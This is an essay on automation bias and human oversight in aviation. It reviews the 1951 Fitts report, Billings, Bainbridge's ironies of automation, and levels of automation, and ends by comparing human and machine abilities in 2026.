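# Automation bias in aviation and what it shows about human oversight of algorithmic systems

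## Background: how pilots became supervisors of automatic systems

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue, or on its absence, instead of looking for and checking information oneself. The term comes from research on airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation created opportunities for error. They describe the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. The short cut usually works because the equipment is usually right, but it can lead to errors when the equipment is wrong.

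Those occasions matter beyond aviation. Hospitals, welfare offices, armed forces and software firms now put people in charge of algorithms and expect them to notice and stop bad outputs. Human oversight means that people watch an algorithmic system and can correct, override or stop it. Laws and companies rely on this oversight to catch a machine's errors, so it is important to know how people actually behave in that role. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Airline cockpits are a good place to test that worry because researchers have studied them for decades and because pilots are trained, accountable and aboard the aircraft themselves.

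### What the equipment does

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces for the pilot. It repeatedly compares a sensor measurement, such as the bank of the wings, with the value the pilot wants and moves the surfaces to reduce the difference. The simplest autopilots only keep the wings level. More advanced ones hold a compass heading and an altitude that the pilot dials in on a panel, or follow a radio beam down to a runway. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed or power setting.

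The flight management system is the onboard computer that turns the flight plan into targets for the autopilot and autothrottle. Before departure, the pilots type in the plan on a keypad with a small screen, and the computer works out the track over the ground, the climb, the descent and the speeds. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA study of the cockpits of its day, reports that the system on one new airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, had 32,500 stored navigation points and 50 pages of display. When a flight management system rejected an entry, it did not explain the mistake, and it could accept a valid entry for the wrong place and guide the aircraft there.

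Alerting systems alert pilots with a light, message, horn or recorded voice when a sensor reading crosses a set limit. They warn of problems such as flaps not set for takeoff, a drift away from the chosen altitude, or rising ground ahead. Most only advise, and the pilot has to act. Designers added several as a second line of defence in case a pilot skipped a checklist item. Billings thought, based on incident reports, that after long dependable service these backups had in practice become the first line of defence. However, some crews ignored early ground proximity warning systems or switched them off because they gave so many false alarms.

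### From stabiliser to fly-by-wire

Hiram Maxim patented a stabilising device for aircraft in 1891, twelve years before the first powered flight. Orville Wright won a trophy in 1913 for flying hands-off with an automatic stabiliser. By the 1930s long-distance pilots considered autopilots essential. The autopilot Wiley Post carried on his solo flight around the world in 1933 controlled pitch, roll and yaw, and the *New York Times* predicted that commercial flying would be automatic.

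Autopilots could steer by the radio beacons of the late 1940s and early 1950s. A beacon's signal narrows as the aircraft approaches it, which made early versions of these autopilots turn abruptly, and crews who took pride in a smooth ride disconnected them from the beacon. The jet airliners that arrived in the 1950s were faster and less stable than propeller aircraft, so engineers gave them devices such as yaw dampers, which counter a sideways swing of the nose without any attention from the pilot.

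The flight director also came into wide use with jets. This instrument displays the pitch and bank that will keep the aircraft on course, so the pilot still moves the controls but a computer works out where to move them. According to Billings, people worried that pilots who flew by the director would lose track of the raw navigation data. They were describing something very close to what was later named automation bias.

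Digital computers changed the cockpit quickly. Ground proximity warnings entered service in 1975. Flight management systems and cathode-ray screens followed within a few years, in aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. Pilots came to call this design the glass cockpit. In the Airbus A320, a fly-by-wire aircraft introduced in the late 1980s, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Its software also sets limits on bank and pitch that the pilot cannot exceed without turning off part of the system.

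The MD-11, introduced in 1990, automated the management of aircraft systems. If a hydraulic pump failed, its computers reconfigured the system before informing the crew. The manufacturer's chief of operations for the MD-11 summarized the philosophy this way: where designers know what they want the pilot to do, "don't tell him, do it". *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, a later NASA account by Rudisill, adds satellite navigation, larger databases and more autopilot modes, but describes the same role for the pilot.

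Meanwhile, crews shrank. Better radios had made the radio operator unnecessary, and automatic navigation had replaced the navigator. The remaining crew was two pilots and a flight engineer, who ran and monitored the electrical, hydraulic, fuel and air systems. By the early 1980s, manufacturers had simplified and automated enough of the engineer's work for two pilots to fly a large, complex airliner without a flight engineer.

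In 1981, a US presidential task force on crew size concluded that automation in one new model, the DC-9-80, had changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature. Billings disagreed, arguing that automation had replaced much of the pilot's continuous manual work with the mental work of operating the automatic systems and keeping track of what they were doing.

### Programming and watching

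He describes the change in terms of three layers of control. The inner layer is keeping the aircraft steady from moment to moment, the middle layer is choosing its heading, altitude and speed, and the outer layer is choosing the route to the destination. Autopilots took over the steadying and later the holding of headings and altitudes, and flight management systems took over the route. At each step the pilot made fewer and slower adjustments and had more displays to read. By 1991 pilots had to steer by hand only while taxiing to the runway and taking off. They could then leave the automation in control until the aircraft had landed and was on the runway.

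Researchers call the pilot's remaining role supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Billings distinguishes management by consent, in which the automation waits for the pilot's approval before starting the next phase of its plan, from management by exception, in which it goes ahead unless the pilot objects. The A320 needed an action from the pilot before it would start a programmed descent, but flight management systems in general could run a whole flight by exception. Management by consent keeps the pilot better informed as long as the pilot considers each step before approving it, but Billings saw that approval might become perfunctory. Anyone designing an approval step for an algorithm's output faces the same difficulty.

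Watching automatic systems is not always restful, either. Pilots used to sum up their duties as "aviate, navigate, communicate", and Rudisill adds a fourth, managing the interface. Automation reduces the work of cruising, which was already quiet, but may add to the work of climbing and descending near an airport, when air traffic control changes the route and a pilot has to type in the change while looking out for other aircraft. Billings could not tell whether this is inherent in automation or a result of clumsy keypads and menus.

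### An invented flight

On a hypothetical flight, two pilots take a twin-engined airliner across an ocean at night with 20 tonnes of fuel, split equally between the left and right tanks. Their airline requires that every half hour they compare the fuel remaining with the fuel the engines have burned. A monitoring computer makes the same comparison continuously, and in three years neither pilot has known it to miss anything.

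A few hours into the flight, a pipe on the left side begins to leak. A software fault prevents the computer from alerting the pilots. They are busy steering around thunderstorms and have skipped the last two comparisons, and because no message appears on the screen, they assume the fuel is fine. Once the engines have burned 8 tonnes, the tanks should hold 12, but they hold only 10.4. The gauges correctly show 6 tonnes on the right and 4.4 on the left, but nobody has added the two readings.

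Then a message appears with an instruction to move fuel from right to left, because the software has classed the difference between the tanks as an ordinary imbalance. An ordinary imbalance would leave the total at 12 tonnes, but 1.6 tonnes are missing, which points to a leak. The pilots follow the instruction, and fuel from the right tank starts to drain out through the broken pipe too.

Missing the leak was an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. Moving the fuel was a commission error, which means following wrong automated advice without checking it or despite available evidence against it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, defines the two errors in much these terms. The definition of a commission error covers two different failures. A pilot may never add up the gauges, or may add them up, get 10.4 and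 believe the message anyway. A reminder to check the gauges could help in the first case but would do little in the second, where the pilot has already checked them.

Researchers define complacency as checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. By this definition, a crew that skips too many checks is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. But it is hard to say how often a busy crew should check a computer that has been right for three years. Unless someone sets a standard in advance, a skipped check will seem sensible until an accident makes it look negligent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role.

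Someone had also decided, long before takeoff, that the computer would compare the fuel figures continuously and the pilots would compare them every half hour. Deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which go to machines is called function allocation. An account of engineering psychology published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) puts this decision first. Practitioners start from the system's goal, work back to the functions it needs, and predict whether automation or a person will perform each one more reliably and cheaply.

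Human oversight on this flight consisted of the half-hourly rule and the pilots' power to leave the fuel where it was, so on paper it lasted the whole ocean crossing. Writers in other fields have borrowed the terms for both kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies them to clinicians, who may follow bad AI advice despite what they know of the patient, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

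### Two commissions and four kinds of evidence

Two documents frame most later argument about how to divide work between people and machines. The first is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). Paul Fitts was a psychologist who had headed the Psychology Branch of the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body planning the country's future air traffic system, paid for him and nine other psychologists to draw up a research programme. To help decide which of the system's functions to give to people and which to machines, they listed what each then did better. They also urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down.

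Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center drew on 35 years of observing pilots, controllers and manufacturers to write a set of principles for automation that leaves the pilot in command. He was responding to the US airlines' trade body, the Air Transport Association, which complained in 1989 that there was no "scientifically based philosophy of automation" that would describe when a task should go to the machine and when to the pilot. Nearly four decades after the earlier report, the industry was still asking much the same question, although automated aircraft were already carrying passengers.

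Both works are design theory. They set out what a human supervisor would need in order to do the job, but they rest more on expert judgement than on measurement. In experiments, researchers can plant a known fault and count who misses it, but the participants are often students, nobody's life is at risk, and faults occur far more often than in service. Accident and incident reports cover real crews and real stakes, sometimes with a second-by-second record. Because these reports start from things that went wrong, they cannot give the rate at which other crews caught the same fault. In field studies, researchers observe or question working pilots on ordinary flights. These studies are useful for learning about pilots' habits but less so for rare failures, since few happen while a researcher is in the cockpit.

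## The 1951 Fitts report on dividing work between people and machines

The project began in December 1949 with discussions among Paul Fitts; Morris Viteles, chair of the National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology; and Dean Brimhall of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran US air traffic control. The ten psychologists, who came from eight laboratories, started full-scale work in June 1950. They visited control centres, manufacturers and government agencies over the summer, wrote a first draft during ten days in August, and revised it three times with the help of more than 25 outside critics. The report came out in March 1951 with Fitts as editor. Fitts and his colleagues declined to say who had written which chapter because they considered the report a group effort.

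One of the ten, Alphonse Chapanis, had already shown that psychologists could help prevent pilot errors. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts that in 1943 he investigated why pilots of several American warplanes kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The two controls sat side by side and looked almost the same. Pilots stopped making the mistake once the wheel control had a small rubber-tyred wheel on its end and the flap control had a wedge. Viteles stated the general principle in his foreword to the 1951 report: "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines."

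Most of the report is about air traffic control, which in 1950 ran on paper strips and telephone calls. As an airliner passed each radio beacon, its pilot reported the position to a ground station, and someone there telephoned it to a control centre. A controller wrote it on the flight's strip, moved the strip along a board, and estimated where the aircraft would be 15 minutes later. When the project's interviewer asked 35 senior route controllers what slowed them down, 34 complained about communication delays. The government planned to replace much of this equipment, so it had to decide how much of the new system should be automatic.

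### Four possible jobs for the controller

Chapter III, which contains the famous list, begins with four systems that engineers might build. Fitts and colleagues offered them only to show the range of possibilities, and warned that some might be less feasible or desirable than others.

Some people thought aviation was heading toward fully automatic systems, which would have no human operators and would leave psychologists only production and maintenance to study. Fitts and his colleagues expected people to have "intensive duties" in traffic control for many years. They also pointed out that automatic equipment would not eliminate human error, since people would still have to maintain and calibrate it, and a mistake there could do as much harm as a mistake at the controls.

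In the second system, machines would control the traffic while people watched them, maintained them and took over in an emergency. The case for this arrangement was that machines fail when vacuum tubes burn out or relays wear, so someone has to be there to make intelligent decisions. Fitts and colleagues spent much of the chapter arguing that the arrangement often might not work well.

The third system would leave most of the work to semi-automatic machinery, but people would routinely perform certain critical functions, such as planning and decision making. In the fourth, people would do most of the critical tasks, much as they did in 1950, but with better displays, computers and communication links. The authors did not choose between these two, and they worded most of their research proposals to suit any of the four systems. But they insisted that controllers should have active work, which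 favours the third and fourth.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, regard the four systems as an early recognition that automation comes in levels. A level describes how much of a task the machine does by itself, from offering information to acting without human approval. By 1991, the pilots Billings described worked under something close to the second system for most of a flight.

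### The eleven statements

The authors drew up the Fitts list to help planners choose among such systems. In their view, people surpassed the machines of 1951 at six things:

1. Detecting faint light or sound. On a dark night the eye can pick up the flare of a match 15 miles away, and the ear can almost hear the random collisions of air molecules. However, instruments could respond to wavelengths that people cannot see or hear at all.
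2. Perceiving patterns. People recognise their own car in any light, from any angle and under varying amounts of dust, and engineers had not built an instrument that versatile. The authors inferred that controllers would size up traffic quickly from pictorial displays.
3. Improvising and using flexible procedures. A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, while people may try many others. This is some insurance against a complete breakdown in an emergency.
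4. Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when they matter. Machines had memories too, but were not very good at this kind of selective recall.
5. Reasoning inductively, which means forming a new general principle from a mass of observations. The authors' example was the original idea behind Einstein's theory. Nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could do this.
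6. Exercising judgement. An experienced controller may face an emergency unlike any other and still handle it well by drawing on similar ones they have seen or heard about.

Machines surpassed people at five:

1. Responding quickly to signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely. Even in ideal conditions a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control.
2. Performing repetitive, routine tasks. Machines make fewer errors at these, give more uniform results and do not get bored.
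3. Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. People have trouble clearing old figures from their minds. It is also hard to be sure that they have taken in a new one, which is why controllers often ask pilots to confirm critical information.
4. Reasoning deductively, including calculation. A computer can examine all the possible deductions from a set of assumptions and reject the invalid ones, but people have to supply the assumptions.
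5. Doing many different things at once. The authors described a person working on a hard problem as "essentially a one-channel computer". People can combine activities they have practised a great deal, but even then they may be switching rapidly between them.

The best measurement behind the list is of pilots' reaction time. In 1947 John Milton and colleagues, including Fitts, blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. Pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving a control when using the instruments and 1.35 seconds when looking at the ground. An autopilot would have responded much faster. These pilots also knew that they were about to be asked to recover the aircraft. A pilot who has been watching an autopilot for four uneventful hours has no such warning and would probably take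 longer than 1.55 seconds to begin an unexpected takeover.

Most of the other statements rest on everyday examples or on general knowledge among psychologists, and some overlap. Fitts and colleagues described good judgement as largely a matter of good long-term memory, so the fourth and sixth human strengths are not independent. They called judgement "nebulous" and admitted that psychologists did not fully understand flexibility either. It is hard to assign tasks to people based on abilities that nobody can define very well.

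Both halves of the list refer to "present-day machines", and Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Some of the list is now out of date. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou pointed to computers that learned from data and, under certain circumstances, beat people at chess, face recognition and lip-reading. Fitts himself came to regard the list as somewhat misleading.

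The Fitts report said that a planner dividing up the work would have to weigh several things besides the list, including cost, technical feasibility, the time needed to train operators, and how many years a person could last in the job. Many controllers told Fitts and his colleagues that fifteen years was a long time to work in traffic control.

### Why machines should monitor people

Monitoring is not on the list. The first statement, about sharp eyes and ears, does not imply that people are good at it, because noticing a faint signal when you are looking for one is different from staying ready for hours in case one comes. Fitts and colleagues thought that people were, on the whole, poor monitors, and they gave their reasons a few pages before the list.

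Fitts and his colleagues assumed that a person should be ready to take over critical functions if the machine breaks down. That person will have to make good decisions immediately, which requires knowing where the aircraft are and what they have been doing for the past few minutes. Since nobody knows when the machine will fail, the person has to stay alert and follow the traffic the whole time. But Fitts and his colleagues also argued, citing Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, that people in jobs with long periods of inactivity become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They concluded that monitoring is "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert.

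An alarm would not entirely solve this. The Fitts report considered a system that forced the monitor's attention to the equipment at the moment it failed, and concluded that the monitor's immediate reactions might still be far from adequate. An alarm can get a controller's attention, but the controller still has to work out which aircraft are converging. Researchers now call such a person "out of the loop", meaning that the person no longer follows the process closely enough to take over well.

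Fitts and colleagues also compared the reliability of people and machines. Machines are fallible, but engineers can generally build them to perform a specific function with fewer errors than a person would make. The team therefore asserted, without qualification, that safety in air traffic control should not rest primarily on people.

The Fitts report took the railways as its precedent. They had long ago divided the work, so that people kept the trains moving and automatic machines did most of the watching for possible collisions. Air traffic controllers in 1950 did both jobs. If aviation followed the railways, controllers would keep the planning, which is active work that draws on judgement, and equipment would check that their plans were safe.

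Fitts and his colleagues concluded from this that "in general machines should monitor humans", which they knew was the reverse of the usual view. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone in an aircraft or on the ground to break a basic safety rule, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

A device that blocks a dangerous instruction is a stronger measure than a warning, which pilots can miss, switch off or come to depend on. The device works whether or not anyone is paying attention. But it can only enforce rules that its designers could state exactly in advance, and someone still has to find out when it has failed.

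People did monitor electrical substations, and Fitts and colleagues accepted that in certain special cases a person might be a more dependable monitor than a machine. They did not say what would make a case special.

The controllers they interviewed had other priorities. Asked which of their staff's tasks a machine could do as well or better, 18 of the 35 route controllers named posting flight information and 16 named calculating and estimating. Only one mentioned warning of collisions, and only one mentioned detecting errors. The interviews were loosely structured, so a controller who did not mention collision warnings was not necessarily against them. And 17 of the 35 asked for altitude interlocks, matching panels of lights in the tower and the control centre that showed which altitudes were free near an airport. They seem to have wanted help keeping aircraft apart, even if few thought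 of it as a machine checking their work.

Roscoe, one of the outside critics of the 1951 drafts, later described machines monitoring people as a "once radical notion" that had become a cornerstone of system design. The view of human weakness behind that notion also lasted. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) puts monitoring for unexpected, infrequent events first among controllers' vulnerabilities. It also recommends choosing what to automate in order to compensate for human weaknesses and use human strengths, which is close to what Fitts and colleagues had in mind in 1951.

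### Active work and unused skills

The argument about monitoring led to two recommendations for the work left to people. The work should be active, because activity keeps operators alert, helps them keep up with the situation, and lets them learn and stay proficient. It should also be interesting in itself, although the report acknowledged that there was no simple set of rules for making a job interesting.

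The Fitts report warned that operators could lose proficiency because skills fade without use. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand, and one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose some skill in landing manually. Operators would then need special training, above all for emergencies. This loss of skill makes the takeover problem worse. Supervisors get less practice as automation becomes more dependable, and when it fails, they have to do by hand something they may not have done for months.

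Equipment can also prevent people from acquiring a skill, as the interviewer found in the control centres. Assistants had previously learned the job by watching and helping the controllers. New boards for the flight strips put them on opposite sides, so in most centres the assistants could not see what the controllers were doing. Two chief controllers said that they had no assistants ready for promotion, although some had been in the post for more than two years. The effect on training was unintended, and the report said the CAA might soon have to set up special schools to make up for it.

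De Winter and Dodou argue that Fitts and colleagues deserve more credit for these warnings, because later researchers presented the problems of takeover and skill loss as discoveries of the computer age. They also note that in 1998, nearly half a century after the report, the National Research Council was still calling for urgent research on the consequences of skill loss in air traffic control. Nobody had yet established how much skill controllers would lose or how much it would matter.

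### What the authors knew and what they guessed

Fitts and colleagues said their information was fairly complete on some points, but that on others their statements were "little better than informed opinions". They considered the information on human sensory capacities fairly complete, since physiologists, physicists and psychologists had measured these extensively. They also thought the knowledge available at the time gave good support to their two recommendations about active and interesting work.

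Fitts and his colleagues were much less sure about overload. During disasters, automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely under the number of calls, and informed people believed that human switchboard operators would have put at least some of them through. This suggested that people might cope with overload better than machines. But Fitts and his colleagues described their information as very sketchy, and the comparison with human operators was hypothetical. They proposed studying the records of telephone systems in wartime, floods and power failures.

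Fitts and his colleagues expressed different degrees of confidence that people are poor monitors. In the main argument, they wrote that there was evidence of people being poor monitors "in certain kinds of tasks". In the chapter's summary, they said they believed that people are poor monitors on the whole. In the research programme, they called this a hypothesis that "needs to be tested in various work situations", and explained in a footnote that stating a hypothesis did not mean they expected tests to support it. Only the most cautious version fits their evidence. Mackworth had studied people keeping watch, but the report described no experiment in which anyone supervised an automatic traffic system and had to take over from it.

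Viteles picked out the same claim in his foreword. He expected readers to question whether people were such poor monitors and whether machines should be mainly responsible for monitoring. He did not take a side, but he thought the question was worth raising because researchers already had the methods to settle it.

As evidence, the report amounts to the considered judgement of ten well-informed people. The agreement of 25 critics adds some support, but many of them worked in the same small field, and one of the ten authors, Walter Grether, also sat on the committee that submitted the report to the government. The report is still more useful than most expert opinion because its main claims could be proved wrong. If people are poor monitors, they should miss failures of an automatic system that they would have noticed while doing the work themselves. If they need to have been following the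 traffic in order to take over, those who have only been watching should recover more slowly and make worse decisions. If unused skills fade, pilots who seldom fly by hand should fly less accurately when they have to. To study the first of these, the report suggested beginning with power plants and military lookout posts, where people were already employed to watch for rare events.

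## Objections to dividing work by comparing people with machines

Planners who read the 1951 list literally would assign each task to people or machines, depending on which perform it better. In a 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou, Older and colleagues collected practitioners' opinions and found that the list or some variant of it was still the most widely used method of function allocation. By then psychologists had been objecting to it for more than thirty years. Some of the strongest critics accepted the individual comparisons but doubted that a planner could use them to arrive at a good division of work.

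### Describing people in machine terms

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in every existing version of the list but objected to comparing people with machines at all. A planner who makes the comparison has to describe both in the same engineering terms: speed, force, accuracy, storage capacity. Once someone has described a task that way, an engineer can in principle build a machine that does it, and probably does it better. To the extent that a person is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". He thought people and machines were complementary, and that a good design uses people for the flexibility that machines lack entirely and machines for the consistency that people lack.

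Fitts had reached much the same paradox a year earlier, in 1962. He wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could use the model to build a device that performed the function as well or better. Any task that engineers still could not automate was therefore one that psychologists did not yet understand. He said he had fallen into a "trap" by trying to make a list at all.

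De Winter and Dodou consider the paradox fallacious, because Fitts and colleagues reserved for people the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. They also point out that Viteles, in the foreword, quoted a warning against relying exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour. This is a fair answer to the charge that the 1951 report treated people as machines, but not to Fitts's own version, in which the abilities reserved for people are only those that psychologists have yet to explain.

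Machine learning has since undermined one premise of the paradox. Fitts assumed that engineers would need a model of how a person does a task before they could automate it. Engineers now train programs on examples of a task, and often nobody can say how the trained program does it. So our inability to specify a task is no longer a good reason to expect that people will keep doing it.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate Jordan's objection more harshly. They argue that engineers have always set the terms of the comparison, that people therefore rarely compare well, and that researchers in the field came to see human variability as a defect. They think this variability keeps systems running when real work differs from what the designers imagined. Some of their evidence against Fitts is weak. They attribute to him a complaint that "we have hardly attempted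 to improve the worker himself", but the page they cite is in front matter written by Viteles. Their claim that people rarely compare well also fits poorly with Fitts's list, which gives people six advantages and machines five.

### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, focused more on the jobs designers leave people than on how designers describe people. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical production, but took some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often come with little support, and tend to include the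 hardest ones.

An expert operator who has watched an automatic process for months may perform like a beginner when taking over. Timing and judging the size of each correction are the skills that fade most without practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new setting with a few well-judged adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. The out-of-practice operator will also find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction.

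Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the automation has no time for that. Takeovers also demand more skill than ordinary running, because they usually happen when something has gone wrong.

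Checking the automation is no easier. Designers install it because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the designers automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor standard to check them against. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Some plants made operators log readings to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until the process is out of control.

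Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. She wanted equipment to shut down automatically where this is cheap and simple, but an aircraft can't simply shut down in flight and has to be kept stable. If a process can fail within seconds, with unacceptable consequences, and no reliable automatic response is possible, she thought nobody should build it. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

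De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts and colleagues had already warned about unpractised skills and unready monitors. They had, but only in the text around the list. The list itself compares tasks one at a time, so a planner using it can miss how automating one task affects pilots' performance on another. Suppose, as an invented example, that over 10,000 flights pilots flying by hand make 5 serious errors in routine flying and mishandle 2 emergencies, for a total of 7 failures. An autopilot would make only 1 error in routine flying, so the planner gives it that task. If the pilots, now out of practice, mishandle 8 emergencies, the total rises to 9. If they mishandle 4, it falls to 5. The comparison on routine flying is correct in both cases, but the planner can't tell from it which outcome to expect. The outcome depends on how fast pilots lose skill and how much they practise, neither of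 which Bainbridge measured.

### The substitution myth

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) went further. They argued that lists like the one from 1951, later nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at", cannot help people and automation work together, and they urged developers to stop asking who does what. They argued that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore rejected the belief that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which Sarter and colleagues had named the substitution myth in 1997. In their view, a new machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, so a fixed list of them is out of date as soon as the machine arrives.

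Hollnagel and Dekker give an example from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods. Anaesthetic teams had received new monitors for patients on heart-lung machines. The standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so they worked out a set-up routine. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned channels to one window and brought that window up on the screen. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A mislabelled channel could mislead the whole team. A planner who asked only whether people or monitors were better at tracking blood pressure would not have predicted any of this set-up work.

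In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues explain such effects in terms of dependence. Automating part of a job makes the people doing the rest depend on the machine in new ways, so they need to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it when something goes wrong. David Woods, who co-wrote this article and the 2002 paper, calls capable machines that give people none of this information "strong silent automation".

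De Winter and Dodou object that none of this, including the advice to make the crew and the computer good team-mates, tells a designer which of the two should compare the fuel figures. Such advice is also hard to test because it makes no definite predictions. They defend the list as a scientific theory because it is simple and easy to understand, covers many kinds of machine, and correctly predicts that designers will automate routine tasks and leave diagnosis and planning to people. More detailed methods tend to be narrower. Wu and colleagues (2008), for example, calculated how long a car should delay its messages to the driver, based on the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road. De Winter and Dodou question whether those calculations would hold outside the laboratory.

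This defence concedes a lot, because De Winter and Dodou say that the theory aims to explain allocations designers have already made, not to guide engineering decisions. But Fitts and colleagues drew up the list to help plan a traffic system that nobody had built. Predicting that designers will automate routine work also doesn't show that they should. However, if designers took Dekker and Woods's advice and dropped the question of who does what, they would still answer it, but without having thought about it. It seems better to treat the list's answer as a first draft, then find out what new work the machine creates and whether people will be able to do it.

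### Levels and stages of automation

The literal rule also assumes that a task goes entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, which people operate from a distance with varying amounts of help from a computer. They drew up a scale of ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated. In outline, the computer:

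1. gives no help, so the person does everything;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so;
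10. acts entirely on its own, without regard to the person.

Billings's management by consent corresponds to level 5, and his management by exception is close to level 6.

The scale mostly concerns choosing and carrying out actions. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage.

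The fuel check on the invented ocean flight went through all four stages. To acquire the information, sensors measured the fuel in each tank and the fuel burned. The analysis consisted of adding the two tank readings and comparing the total with what should have been left. The options for the decision included moving fuel between the tanks, isolating the leaking side, or heading for a nearer airport. The computer suggested one of these, which is level 4, and the pilots carried out the transfer themselves.

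The pilots formally had complete authority over the decision and the action, but they were choosing between actions based on a wrong diagnosis, because the computer had misclassified a leak as an ordinary imbalance at the analysis stage. A single level of automation for the whole task would not show this. A designer who looked at each stage separately might have the computer display the expected and measured totals side by side and leave the diagnosis to the crew.

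The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the military stop debating levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues agree. They argue that no single level describes a mission, because a mission involves many functions running at the same time and each may pass between person and computer at any moment. They add that the levels are not always in a clear order, and the board complained that developers treated them as successive steps toward more autonomy. Dividing the task into four stages addresses some of these objections, but it does not help a designer decide when control should change hands.

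Researchers were already studying how to switch control between people and computers during a task when Bainbridge reviewed the work. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Chu and Rouse (1979) had a computer start taking over decisions. If the operator was steering by hand, it started when one other task was waiting; if the autopilot was steering, it started when three were waiting. Switching also burdens operators, because they must always know which tasks the computer has.

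### The eleven statements in late 2026

The comparisons in the list need redoing as machines improve. De Winter and Dodou argued in 2011 that the list still broadly applied, partly because the strong artificial intelligence promised in the 1960s had not arrived, but that argument is much weaker now.

People are no longer better than machines at detecting faint signals. By the late 1970s, television cameras could already work in less light than the human eye needs.

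People and machines are more closely matched at perceiving patterns. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested AI models and found that most of the remaining errors came from visual perception. People are therefore most likely to still have an advantage in vision.

The third human advantage was improvising. AI agents now draw up and revise their own plans, so machines are no longer limited to the kinds of solution their designers foresaw. This doesn't show that they improvise well. Bradshaw and colleagues warned in 2013, before today's agents existed, that software may perform very well in the circumstances its designers intended and fail badly when the situation changes.

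The fourth human advantage was storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part. IBM's Watson could answer general-knowledge questions by 2010, and language models now do so on almost any subject. The fifth advantage was inductive reasoning. Machine learning is a form of induction, since it draws general rules from many examples, but Fitts and colleagues were thinking of new principles like Einstein's, a much higher standard.

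Judgement is the hardest of the six abilities to score. De Winter and Dodou argue that statistical prediction by computer was already competing with human judgement, citing a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues. Such predictions draw on many similar past cases, so they are little evidence of how a machine would compare with a controller facing an unprecedented emergency, which was the case Fitts and colleagues had in mind.

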